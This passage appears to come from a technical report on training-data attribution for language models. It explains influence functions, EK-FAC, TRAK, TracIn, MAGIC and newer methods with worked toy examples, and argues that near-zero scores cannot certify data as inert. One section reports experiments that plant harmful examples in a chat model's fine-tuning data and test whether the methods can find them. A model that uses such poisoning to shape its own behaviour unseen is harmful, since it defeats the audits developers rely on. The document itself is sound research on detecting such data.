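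The Hessian is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. Each entry gives how fast the slope of the loss along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. If the trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, the Hessian describes how steeply the ground rises in each direction. Its inverse converts a push on the parameters into the distance they move. The same push moves them a short way up a steep wall but a long way along a nearly flat floor. Koh and Liang interpret the steepness as resistance from the other training examples. If millions of documents hold a parameter in place, removing one of them hardly moves it.

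The model that learns the mean of 1, 3, 4 and 8 is simple enough to check by hand. Its one parameter is $\theta$, and its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so $H = 1$. At $\theta = 4$ the gradient for the 8 is $4 - 8 = -4$, and the formula predicts that removing the 8 will move the mean by

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times (-4) = -1$$

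The true change is −1.33, from 4 to 2.67. The formula predicts only −1 because it uses the curvature measured with the 8 still included. The 8 supplied a quarter of that curvature, so removing it leaves 0.75, and −1 divided by 0.75 is −1.33. For any $n$ numbers with mean $m$, removing $x$ changes the mean by $(m-x)/(n-1)$, but the formula predicts $(m-x)/n$. The prediction is 25 percent too small with four examples and one part in a million too small with a million.

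### Which assumptions large models break

The derivation assumes that training has converged, that the problem is convex and that the change is small. If training has not reached a minimum, the slope at $\hat\theta$ is not zero. If the loss does not curve upwards in every direction, $H$ may have no inverse, or the formula may describe a point that is not a minimum. If the change is large, the real curve may move away from the straight line used to approximate it, making the estimate inaccurate.

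Large language models don't meet the first two assumptions. Developers stop training when the budget or the data runs out, whether or not the loss has stopped falling. Deep networks also have many flat directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the classical influence function ill-defined for deep networks for this reason. For example, with one common type of unit, doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it changes no output, so the loss is exactly flat in that direction.

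The third assumption is more reasonable for one document among billions than for all the books from one publisher. The formula also uses only the final parameters, so it does not account for the order of training, even though order alone can determine whether an example has an effect.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists. As Kreer and colleagues note, this is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Damping multiplies the estimated effect in a direction with curvature $h$ by $h/(h+\lambda)$, so it shrinks some effects much more than others. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a small image network that had not converged. At that setting, a direction with curvature 1 keeps 99 percent of its estimated effect, while a direction with curvature 0.001 keeps 9 percent. Damping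 therefore shrinks effects most in the flat directions, where the other data constrains the parameters least and a rare document could most easily have an effect.

### Why a zero score is not a bound

An influence score near zero predicts, to first order, that removing the example will have a small effect, but it does not limit how large the effect can be. In the four-number example, the model's answer is 4, so on a test example with value 4 the loss and its slope are both zero. Every training example, including the 8, therefore gets a score of exactly zero. Yet removing the 8 moves the mean to 2.67 and raises the test loss to 0.89.

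A similar problem arises when a language model answers a question with near certainty. Its loss on the answer and the slope of that loss are both close to zero, so every document scores low, even one that taught it the answer. Measuring the model's raw score for the answer instead of the loss can avoid this problem, but any claim about influence then concerns the raw score, not the loss.

A score of zero can also be correct for removing one data point but misleading if a second is removed too. The 4 scores zero for its effect on the mean, which is right only while the 8 is still in the data. To set an upper limit on a data point's effect, we would need to know how much the slope could change as its weight goes from full to zero, for each relevant combination of other data. None of the methods below calculates that.

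### Making the curvature affordable

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the Hessian would have about $10^{21}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid constructing the full matrix by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much work as a gradient. Repeated products are enough to approximate $s = H^{-1}\nabla f$. Scoring each training example then takes only its gradient and one multiplication with $s$.

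Their faster version of this calculation starts with $v = \nabla f$ and repeats the update

$$s \leftarrow v + (I - H_j)\,s$$

where $H_j$ is the curvature of the loss on one randomly chosen training example. With a single parameter and a constant curvature of 0.5, the updates build up the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. With a curvature of 0.001, a thousand rounds reach only 63 percent of the right value. Stopping early therefore shrinks effects in flat directions, much as damping does.

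EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) stores a compressed Hessian instead. It ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it approximates the Hessian by combining two smaller tables, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A further correction adjusts the scale of the result. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of the full Hessian would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The two smaller tables have 33.6 million entries in total, and inverting each one is enough to invert the combination.

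Fitting the tables takes a lot of computation, but a researcher can reuse them for any number of questions. Kreer and colleagues warn that the compression causes errors that do not vanish with more data. They also describe EK-FAC as limited to linear and convolutional layers, which leaves out influence through attention and normalisation layers. A score near zero therefore means that the method, using simplified curvature, predicts a small first-order effect through the layers it covers.

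TRAK compresses the gradients. It multiplies each one by a random matrix, which reduces billions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand. This roughly preserves the overlaps between gradients, and a table of a few thousand rows is easy to invert. TRAK also replaces the network with a linearised one:

$$f(\theta) \approx f(\hat\theta) + \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The linearised model treats the gradients at $\hat\theta$ as fixed features of the examples. Fitting it is then a convex problem, like ordinary logistic regression, so the influence formula suits it well. The problem now is that the linearised model resembles the real one only near the real model's final parameters.

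TRAK averages over several models to smooth out the quirks of any one. According to *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), this requires one gradient per model for every training example and every question. The projection also limits how small an effect the scores can reveal. With 4,096 projected dimensions, two gradients that do not overlap will typically appear to overlap by about 1.6 percent of the maximum. A near-zero TRAK score therefore predicts a small first-order effect in the linearised model, within the margin of that noise, and cannot distinguish a real effect smaller than the noise from no effect.

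### Averaging over nearby models

Kreer and colleagues deal with the missing inverse by asking about a cloud of models instead of one. The cloud consists of parameter settings close to the trained ones, with settings that fit the training data well counting for more. The Bayesian influence function measures how the average behaviour of the cloud changes when an example gains weight. A standard result from statistical physics makes this a covariance:

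$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[f(\theta)]}{\partial w_z} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(\theta, z),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

Here $w_z$ is the weight on example $z$, and the average is over the models in the cloud. Suppose $f$ is the loss on a question. If the models that do badly on $z$ also do badly on the question, increasing the weight on $z$ will favour models that do well on both.

The method estimates the covariance by starting from the trained parameters and taking repeated small steps. Each step combines the gradient of the training loss with random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. Along the way, the method records the loss on every training text and every question of interest. It does not require inverting a Hessian, and it works at any checkpoint and with any differentiable network. It can also compare individual tokens. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer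 and colleagues found strong links between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three".

In the four-number model with the simplest settings, the covariance predicts that removing the 8 will lower the average output by 1, as the influence function does. For the loss on the test example with value 4, it predicts a rise of 0.03, while the influence function predicts no rise. The average loss over the cloud would actually rise by 0.93, so the covariance can still give a misleadingly low score despite its better treatment of curvature.

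A near-zero score means that the loss on the training text and the behaviour hardly varied together across the sampled models. The score depends on how widely those models are spread and how much noise the sampling steps contain, and nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose those settings. Sampling also adds error. With two thousand independent samples, the error in a correlation would be about 0.02, but successive steps are not independent, so the real error is larger.

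The method suits a few detailed questions better than a whole corpus, because every sample requires a pass over all the texts being compared. On 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models that Kreer and colleagues timed. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) give its current limits as 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters in their conference slides, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*. Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 118,000 times larger than that token limit.

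### Following the path of training

TracIn needs neither convergence nor a Hessian, because it looks at what happened during training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the fact that the total fall in a model's loss on a question is the sum of the changes at each step. If training used one example at a time, one could credit each change to the example used in that step. For small steps, the change is approximately the learning rate times the product of two gradients. Recording every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up the products at $k$ saved checkpoints:

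$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla \ell(\theta_i, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_i, q)$$

where $q$ is the question. The product is positive if a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $q$.

One can compute the same sum for a text that was never in the data, to estimate what it would have done if training had used it at those checkpoints. A high score therefore does not prove that the model trained on $z$. The scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to find mislabelled images, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs, while a later one turned up more trucks, probably because the classifier learned the classes at different times.

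TracIn measures the change an example caused at its own training step, but not how later steps altered that change. In the toy model that trains on example A and then example B, the parameter goes from 0 to 2 to 5. If the output is the parameter itself, A's score is 2 and B's is 3, which add up to the total change of 5. However, A's effect on the final result is only 1.

Garima and colleagues prefer this sort of credit to the effect of deletion when the data contains duplicates. That makes TracIn somewhat safer for deciding which documents to ignore, but only partly, because later copies may have almost no gradient. A near-zero TracIn score means that either the products of the gradients were small at the saved checkpoints or positive and negative products cancelled.

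MAGIC includes everything that TracIn leaves out. It treats the whole training run as one long function that takes a weight for every example and gives the final behaviour. With the seed and data order fixed, the run is repeatable, and its derivative with respect to each weight is the exact influence function for that run. For the toy model, with weights $a$ and $b$ on the two examples, the final parameter is

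$$\theta = 2a + 4b - ab$$

When both weights are 1, the slope with respect to $a$ is $2 - 1 = 1$, which matches the true effect of removing A.

MAGIC finds these slopes for a real run with an algorithm called REPLAY, which goes through training backwards. It starts with the gradient of the measured behaviour with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it reloads the batch and the state from just before the update, including the parameters and any running averages that the training rule keeps. It works out how the weight of each example in the batch affected the measured behaviour through that update, then converts the gradient into one for the earlier state. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions from all the steps.

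Saving every intermediate state of a large model would take far too much space. REPLAY keeps about $\log T$ of them for a run with $T$ steps and recomputes the others as needed, for a total of $T + T\log T$ training steps. If the logarithm is to base 2, a run of half a million steps would need about 19 saved states and 10 million steps of computation. Ilyas and Engstrom say that in practice the method takes three to five times as much computation as training, and the result covers every training example. At that rate, scoring all of Olmo 3's documents for one question would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million, far less than retraining without each document in turn. However, their largest experiment only fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters.

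The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the slopes. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom can often make one smooth by altering it or by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point. The second option leaves the data from those first steps out of the attribution. MAGIC also treats the later data as fixed, so in reinforcement learning it can be used to answer only the replay version of Rege's question.

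Even an exact slope gives only a linear estimate, and Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions became less accurate as they removed more data. The toy model shows why. Removing A and B together takes the parameter from 5 to 0, but their scores of 1 and 3 predict a fall of only 4. If B comes first, the final parameter is $2a + 4b - 2ab$, and A's exact score is 0, which is right for removing A alone. But if B has already been removed, removing A takes the parameter from 2 to 0. A near-zero MAGIC score means that, in one run, slightly changing the example's weight would hardly have affected the output.

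### Many questions at once

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each question, so 500 questions take 500 times as much computation as one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining questions. The exact influences form a table with a row for each question and a column for each training example. Because differentiation is linear, starting REPLAY with a weighted sum of the gradients for all 500 questions returns the same weighted sum of the table's 500 rows, and 50 passes give 50 such sums.

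Fifty sums cannot determine 500 unrelated rows, but the rows may have a lot in common. Chen and colleagues estimate each row by its projection, the closest match they can build from the measured sums. Finding the projection takes one extra forward pass for each backward pass. They offer two ways to choose the mixtures, MAGE and SPELL. MAGE is designed to recover the table as a whole, so questions with large influences dominate. SPELL is designed to give every question equal weight, which works better for predicting how each answer would change.

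Using fewer passes makes the predictions considerably less accurate. In a test with 500 questions on a small language model, SPELL's predictions from 50 passes had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.995 for the full set of 500 passes.

Projection also makes a near-zero score ambiguous, because either the first-order effect is small or the chosen mixtures missed it. Suppose two training examples have true influences of (3, 0) on one question and (0, 1) on another. A single pass measures the sum, (3, 1). The closest multiple of that sum to (0, 1) is (0.3, 0.1), so the second example's influence on the second question shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and the first example, which has no influence on that question, gets a score of 0.3. An exact projection can shorten a question's vector of influences but never lengthen it, so the method tends to understate influence.

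### Estimating influence without data weights

The remaining methods do not differentiate with respect to the weights of training examples. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) works like pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory tests mixtures of samples to work out which patients are positive. It assigns the training examples to overlapping groups and learns a small steering operator for each group. The operator uses the model's activations (its internal signals while it processes text) to shift the model's output. It should improve predictions on the group's examples while changing other predictions little. Applying each operator to a question gives one change in loss per group.

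From these changes, STRIDE works backwards to the individual examples. In its largest setting there are about 11.4 million examples but only 1,000 groups, so countless sets of scores would fit. STRIDE chooses among them by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert y - Mw \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $y$ contains the changes for the groups, $M$ records which examples belong to which group, and $w$ contains the scores. The last term penalises every non-zero score. Dagli and colleagues justify it by arguing that only a small part of the data matters much for any one prediction, and they report that influence was concentrated in this way in the datasets they checked.

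Most of STRIDE's zeros come from that assumption. A problem of this form always has a solution with at most as many non-zero scores as there are groups. More than 99.99 percent of the 11.4 million examples can therefore score exactly zero, whatever their effect on the model. A thousand documents that each made a small contribution could easily all score zero. The method also assumes that effects add up, which is not true for duplicates.

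Dagli and colleagues describe STRIDE's operators as fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the training objective uses no retrained checkpoints. A near-zero STRIDE score means that the method could explain the simulated group effects without that example.

DABGO turns the question around. To explain a sentence that a model wrote, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two altered copies of the model. One takes ten small training steps towards the sentence, and the other takes ten steps away from it. They then compute the loss of both copies on every training text. The score of a text $x$ is the size of the difference:

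$$\big|\,\ell(x, \theta_-) - \ell(x, \theta_+)\,\big|$$

where $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the parameters of the two copies. The idea is that if learning the sentence changes the model's predictions for a training text, learning the text probably affected the sentence. The influence formula gives some support for this, because swapping the training text and the sentence leaves its value unchanged. That symmetry holds for the estimate at the final parameters, though, and real training happened in only one direction.

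For each new sentence, this approach avoids computing a gradient for every training text, but it still takes two passes over the whole corpus. Berdoz and colleagues tested it only on small models. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the score does not distinguish texts that made the sentence more likely from texts that made it less likely. A near-zero score means that the loss on the text was about the same for both copies. That is evidence of a weak connection in the finished model, but the text may still have mattered early in training.

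Similarity retrieval takes the least computation of these methods and measures influence least directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. A separate model first converted about 11 billion pieces of training text into embeddings, lists of 1,024 numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. To explain an output, the system averages Steerling's internal representation of it, uses a small network to convert the average into an embedding of the same kind, and looks up the nearest training texts. Compression cuts each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the index takes up about 808 gigabytes. In a test with 1,000 texts from the index, the search returned the original text in its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time.

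That test checks the search, not the attribution. Madsen and colleagues call their method a proxy for influence and write that they do not estimate the causal effect of removing a training example. The other model produces the embedding of each training text, so the embedding would be the same if Steerling had never trained on that text. A low similarity means only that the text is unlike the output. The text could still have affected the output, for example by teaching the model a habit that it applies to other subjects.

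## How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers can check these estimates on models small enough to retrain many times. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, Ilyas and Engstrom choose random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model without each one. They measure each retrained model's loss on a test question and predict that loss by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the measured and predicted losses, which depends only on their order. It is 1 if the orders match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

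The model that learns the mean of 1, 3, 4 and 8 is enough to show how this works. The influence function predicts that the mean will change by +0.75 without the 1, +0.25 without the 3, 0 without the 4 and −1 without the 8. Suppose a test removes three different pairs:

| Pair removed | Predicted change | New mean | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | +1 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 and 4 | +0.25 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
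| 4 and 8 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

The predicted and actual changes are in the same order, so the LDS is 1, but each prediction is half the actual change. Someone ignoring changes below 0.3 would wrongly conclude from the prediction that the 3 and the 4 together have a negligible effect. Three subsets are also far too few for a reliable score. A method that ordered them at random would get a perfect score one time in six, and swapping two adjacent subsets in the ranking would lower the score to 0.5.

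### MAGIC's results on single runs

MAGIC, which differentiates through all of training, came close to a perfect score in tests by its developers, Ilyas and Engstrom. When they removed random sets of 1 percent of the data, it reached an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. The older methods TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse, with a comparison score of 0.25 for the image classifier and results no better than guessing for Gemma-2B. MAGIC also got the sizes of the changes roughly right, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

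Some of this gap comes from the choice of target. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the result of one training run on the altered data, and the average is over runs. A better method can reduce the first part, but the second is the variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data alone. MAGIC's tests fix the seed and the data order, so the second part is zero and a perfect score is possible. But TRAK and EK-FAC estimate what a newly trained model would do on average, and these tests compare their estimates with one particular model. Their low scores show that they predict that model poorly, but are weaker evidence about how well they predict the average.

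### A model that learns arithmetic

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on language models that were already pretrained, so it only had to follow a fairly short fine-tuning run. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models trained from scratch. These models had 86 million and 152 million parameters and learned from a mixture of web text and four kinds of arithmetic text. The four kinds were worked examples, which solved a problem step by step; primitive facts, which were isolated calculations such as 88 × 2 = 176; verbal procedures, which gave the steps in English sentences; and code traces, which gave them as lines of a program.

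All 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. None of the training problems used that order, though some required multiplying and then adding. The larger model solved all 200 test problems by a third of the way through training, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

MAGIC failed over the full run of the smaller model. The gradient that it carries backwards through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over 30,518 steps that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot hold numbers above about $10^{38}$. Almost 45 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Lee and colleagues then capped the size of the gradient as it went backwards, which made every score finite. With the cap, the LDS was 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure comes from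 only 12 removed subsets, and a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.217 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The test was too small to show that the capped scores are worthless, but it gives no reason to trust them.

The estimates predicted retraining much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained the larger model on new text for 100 more steps from each of four checkpoints, and scored only the text from those steps, in blocks of 512 tokens. For each of these 100-step windows they retrained 48 times, leaving out a random 1 percent of the blocks each time. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the other, which began when the model could solve 17 of the test problems and was just starting to acquire the skill.

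With the smaller model and 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Lee and colleagues don't attribute the drop to window length alone, because batch size also affected the scores and the two varied together across their tests. Still, 100 steps is only about 0.02 percent of the larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining.

Another method, which takes much less compute, multiplies the gradients for a block and a test question at a single checkpoint. Its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so a developer who judged it by its top results would probably have believed it. But its LDS against retraining was between −0.08 and 0.21.

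The later blocks can look inert if their effect is measured as an absolute change in loss rather than a percentage. Removing 1 percent of the blocks changed the test loss about 44 times less in the last window than in the first. But the loss had fallen by a factor of about 600, so the effect was 14 times larger as a share of the remaining loss. An auditor who set the limit $\varepsilon$ as an absolute change could therefore call the late data inert even though its relative effect was larger.

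### Effects on one run and on the procedure

The block scores predicted retraining well only for the run they came from. Lee and colleagues compared four windows that used the same blocks and differed only in batch size, optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters) or damping. The correlations between the block rankings from different windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. For runs of the smaller model with different seeds, the correlations ranged from 0 to 0.08, and the top 5 percent of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

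Patterns by type of text did carry over. When the skill was first appearing, worked examples made up about 2.6 times their share of the most helpful 5 percent of blocks and 2.4 times their share of the most harmful 5 percent. Primitive facts were also over-represented in both groups, and web text was rare in both. A block of worked examples was therefore more likely than most to have a large effect, but one could not tell in advance whether it would help or harm. Each type's average score across all its blocks was close to zero.

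Showing that a block mattered in one run therefore doesn't show that it matters to the training procedure. If each score is the sum of a part shared by all runs and a part specific to one run, a correlation of 0.08 between runs means that the shared part accounts for 8 percent of the variance. A block that scored two standard deviations above average in one run would, on average, score only 0.16 standard deviations above average in the next. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest estimating effects on the procedure by averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds. At a correlation of 0.08, each average would need to include about 100 runs for two independent averages to correlate at 0.9.

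Conversely, an example can have no effect in one run but still have an effect on average across runs. In the toy model with one parameter, example A had an effect of 1 if it came before example B and 0 if it came after, so its average effect is 0.5 if the procedure shuffles the data. An auditor who examined a run in which B came first would correctly find that A had no effect on that model, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the procedure.

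To measure the effect of a whole family, Lee and colleagues went back to the point where the larger model was starting to acquire the skill. They left out 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained the model further on the rest, going through them eight times. They ran three seeds for each family and three more with 3,200 random blocks removed.

| Blocks left out | Problems solved out of 200 | Difference from random removal |
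|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 | – |
| Worked examples | 0 | −148 |
| Primitive facts | 126 | −22 |
| Code traces | 139 | −9 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 | −4.3 |

Without worked examples, the model solved none of the problems with any seed. So the model needed the worked examples as a group, but individual blocks had no consistent ranking across runs. This pattern would make sense if each block could replace many others. However, only the worked examples used the same format as the test, and the arithmetic-trained models got at most 2 percent right when Lee and colleagues gave them problems in plain English. Removing the worked examples may have kept the model from learning the format as well as, or instead of, the arithmetic.

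The number of problems solved after removing verbal procedures did not differ significantly from the number solved after random removal (p = 0.32), but this does not show that verbal procedures had no effect. The results were noisy, with the three random-removal runs solving 143, 146 and 155 problems. A 90 percent confidence interval for the effect of removing verbal procedures runs from about 12 fewer problems solved to 4 more, so the experiment can rule out a loss of more than about 6 percentage points, but not a smaller one. For code traces, the interval runs from about 17 fewer to 1 fewer.

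### Sources of error

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) helps explain why long runs are so difficult. It divides the error of methods that follow the path of training into three parts: any mismatch between the formula and the way the model was trained, the error from the linear approximation, and small differences in how computers round numbers from run to run, which turned out to matter little.

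The largest mismatch was in the optimiser. Most earlier methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW sets each step using running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, so leaving out one example also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the estimate that allows for this, and checked it by dropping single examples from single steps and retraining. For GPT-2, a small language model, the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

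The remaining error came mostly from the linear approximation, and this error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. Both factors make attribution less accurate over a whole pretraining run. Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate, without retraining, which examples have the least reliable scores. In small image classifiers, the estimated ranking of the errors had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true ranking. A developer could use this method to identify which scores to distrust, but it does not set an upper limit on any error.

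### Tests with planted examples

For larger models, researchers often skip the retraining and test whether a method can find examples that ought to be influential. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on two 7-billion-parameter chat models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and concluded that influence functions mostly don't work. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a dataset with 20 harmful examples and used each method to find the example most responsible for a harmful answer. When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods picked a harmful example more than 90 percent of the time. When the 20 harmful examples were mixed with 230 harmless ones, the three methods picked a harmful example 0.1, 0.3 and 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for picking at random. A simple search for training examples with similar internal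 representations scored 97.7 percent.

Li and colleagues give three reasons. First, the curvature of a large model is close to zero in most directions, so after damping is added, the inverse Hessian is nearly a constant multiple of the identity matrix. The compute-intensive correction for curvature then has almost no effect, which fits their finding that methods with and without it often gave nearly the same results. Second, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the gradient-based methods was unstable during training. Third, a change in parameters may not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This last argument is weaker than the others because influence functions multiply the parameter change by the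 gradient of the behaviour, so they depend on the direction of the change as well as its size.

The experiment shows that influence functions are bad at finding this kind of planted data, but it does not show how well they predict the effect of removing an example. The harmful examples mattered as a group, since mixing them in raised the rate of harmful answers from almost zero to 90 percent. But removing any one of them might change very little while the other 19 remain, in which case a low score for each would be correct. Similarity search does not have this problem because it measures resemblance, not effect.

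*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on practical tasks, partly because even an approximate test such as the LDS takes hundreds of retrainings. No method came first on every task, and small changes to a task could change the ranking. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, similarity search scored 0.989 out of a possible 1. When the harmless data also included polite refusals of toxic requests, its score fell to 0.585. Gradient-based methods also scored lower, apparently because they responded to the style of the text. The score of WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads the text directly, barely changed.

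In another task, the methods had to find the training documents behind a fact. Earlier tests of this kind favoured keyword search, because the right documents shared words with the question. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the documents with false ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that shared words were less help. On a model with a billion parameters, the gradient-based method LESS then had a recall of 50 percent within its top 50 results, against 31 percent for keyword search. Their retraining test gives better evidence of influence than these recall figures. When they retrained without the documents that the methods had picked, removing those picked by attribution methods changed the model's answers most.

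### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

If high-scoring examples are influential, deleting them should change the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and those that should most discourage it. They then deleted a set amounting to 2.5 percent of the data, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses, and retrained with the same data order each time.

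Deleting or doubling the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction, and other weights worked no better. Rewriting the responses moved the models in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples where changing the content has an unusually large effect. That seems right, but the scores are predictions about reweighting, and those predictions failed. Editing an example can also have a large effect even when deleting it has little, so a company that has tested only deletion should not assume that edits are harmless.

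Whole training examples may also be the wrong unit for measuring influence. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a language model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by a third but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised small clusters of influential tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The document scores had combined the influence of a few harmful passages with that of a lot of ordinary text.

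### Disagreement between methods

Even without retraining, researchers can check whether different methods give similar answers. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on loss gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task. Agreement between the families was low throughout, and the correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible.

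The comparison involved no retraining, so it cannot show which methods are right, but it limits how many can be. If two rankings are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the true ranking cannot add up to more than 1. For example, if one has a correlation of 0.9 with the true ranking, the other can have at most 0.44.

Schoenegger and Roth also measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method will rank higher, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within families of methods. Between families it never passed 65 percent, except between shared words and embeddings. Some gradient-based methods did well on this measure even though their full rankings were almost uncorrelated. They take this to mean that methods can agree about pairs of documents while disagreeing about the whole list.

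A simpler explanation may be that the two methods agree on some questions and rank documents in roughly opposite orders on others. If two rankings agree on 75 percent of all pairs, their Kendall's tau, a standard measure of correlation, is 0.5. But the pairwise test learns a separate rule for each question, and that rule can be to reverse the first method's order. The test can therefore be accurate on both kinds of question while their correlations average out near zero. Such reversals would be a serious disagreement, because they turn the most helpful documents into the most harmful.

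### Why the bottom of the ranking matters

Low agreement between two methods' full rankings may not matter to a developer looking for causes. If both methods pick the same top 10 out of 1,000 documents, in the same order, and rank the other 990 at random, the correlation between the rankings is only about 0.03. Yet removing the top 10 and retraining will give the same result with either method. Low agreement does matter for a claim that documents had no effect, because such a claim is usually about the other 990, where the two rankings agree only by chance.

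Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking are also more serious. Suppose that 100 examples out of 100,000 matter and that a method places 90 of them in its top 1,000. The shortlist is excellent, but the other 99,000 examples still include 10 that matter. It would therefore be wrong to say that all 99,000 are inert, even though any one of them picked at random almost certainly is. Nobody will retrain to find the mistake, because the low scores are why those examples were not checked.

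A method can have a good LDS and still fail in this way. Suppose there are 10,000 examples whose effects add up exactly. The effect is 30 units for 100 of them and 1 unit for the other 9,900, and half of each group raises the output while half lowers it. A method that scores the 100 strong examples correctly and gives the rest zero will have an LDS of about 0.94 in a test that removes random halves of the data, even though its scores for 99 percent of the examples are wrong. It would predict no change from deleting the 4,950 weak examples that raise the output, but deleting them would lower the output by 4,950 units, compared with 1,500 for deleting the 50 strong examples that raise it. Random subsets hardly ever reveal this error because they remove roughly equal numbers of weak examples that raise the output and weak examples that lower it, so the effects mostly cancel.

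## What attribution has achieved for large language models

Researchers have used attribution to find the causes of several unwanted behaviours in language models, and in the best cases they confirmed a cause by changing the training data and retraining the model. The confirmed causes are groups of examples or whole data sources rather than single documents, and nearly all were found in open models with public training data. When a deployed model misbehaves, usually only its developer can search for the cause, and most of the investigations that developers have published don't include this retraining test.

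### The first study of very large models

Before 2023, researchers had run influence functions only on models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) extended them to four pretrained language models, the largest with 52 billion. Each sequence of training text received a score, which estimated how much adding another copy of the sequence would raise the probability of a given response.

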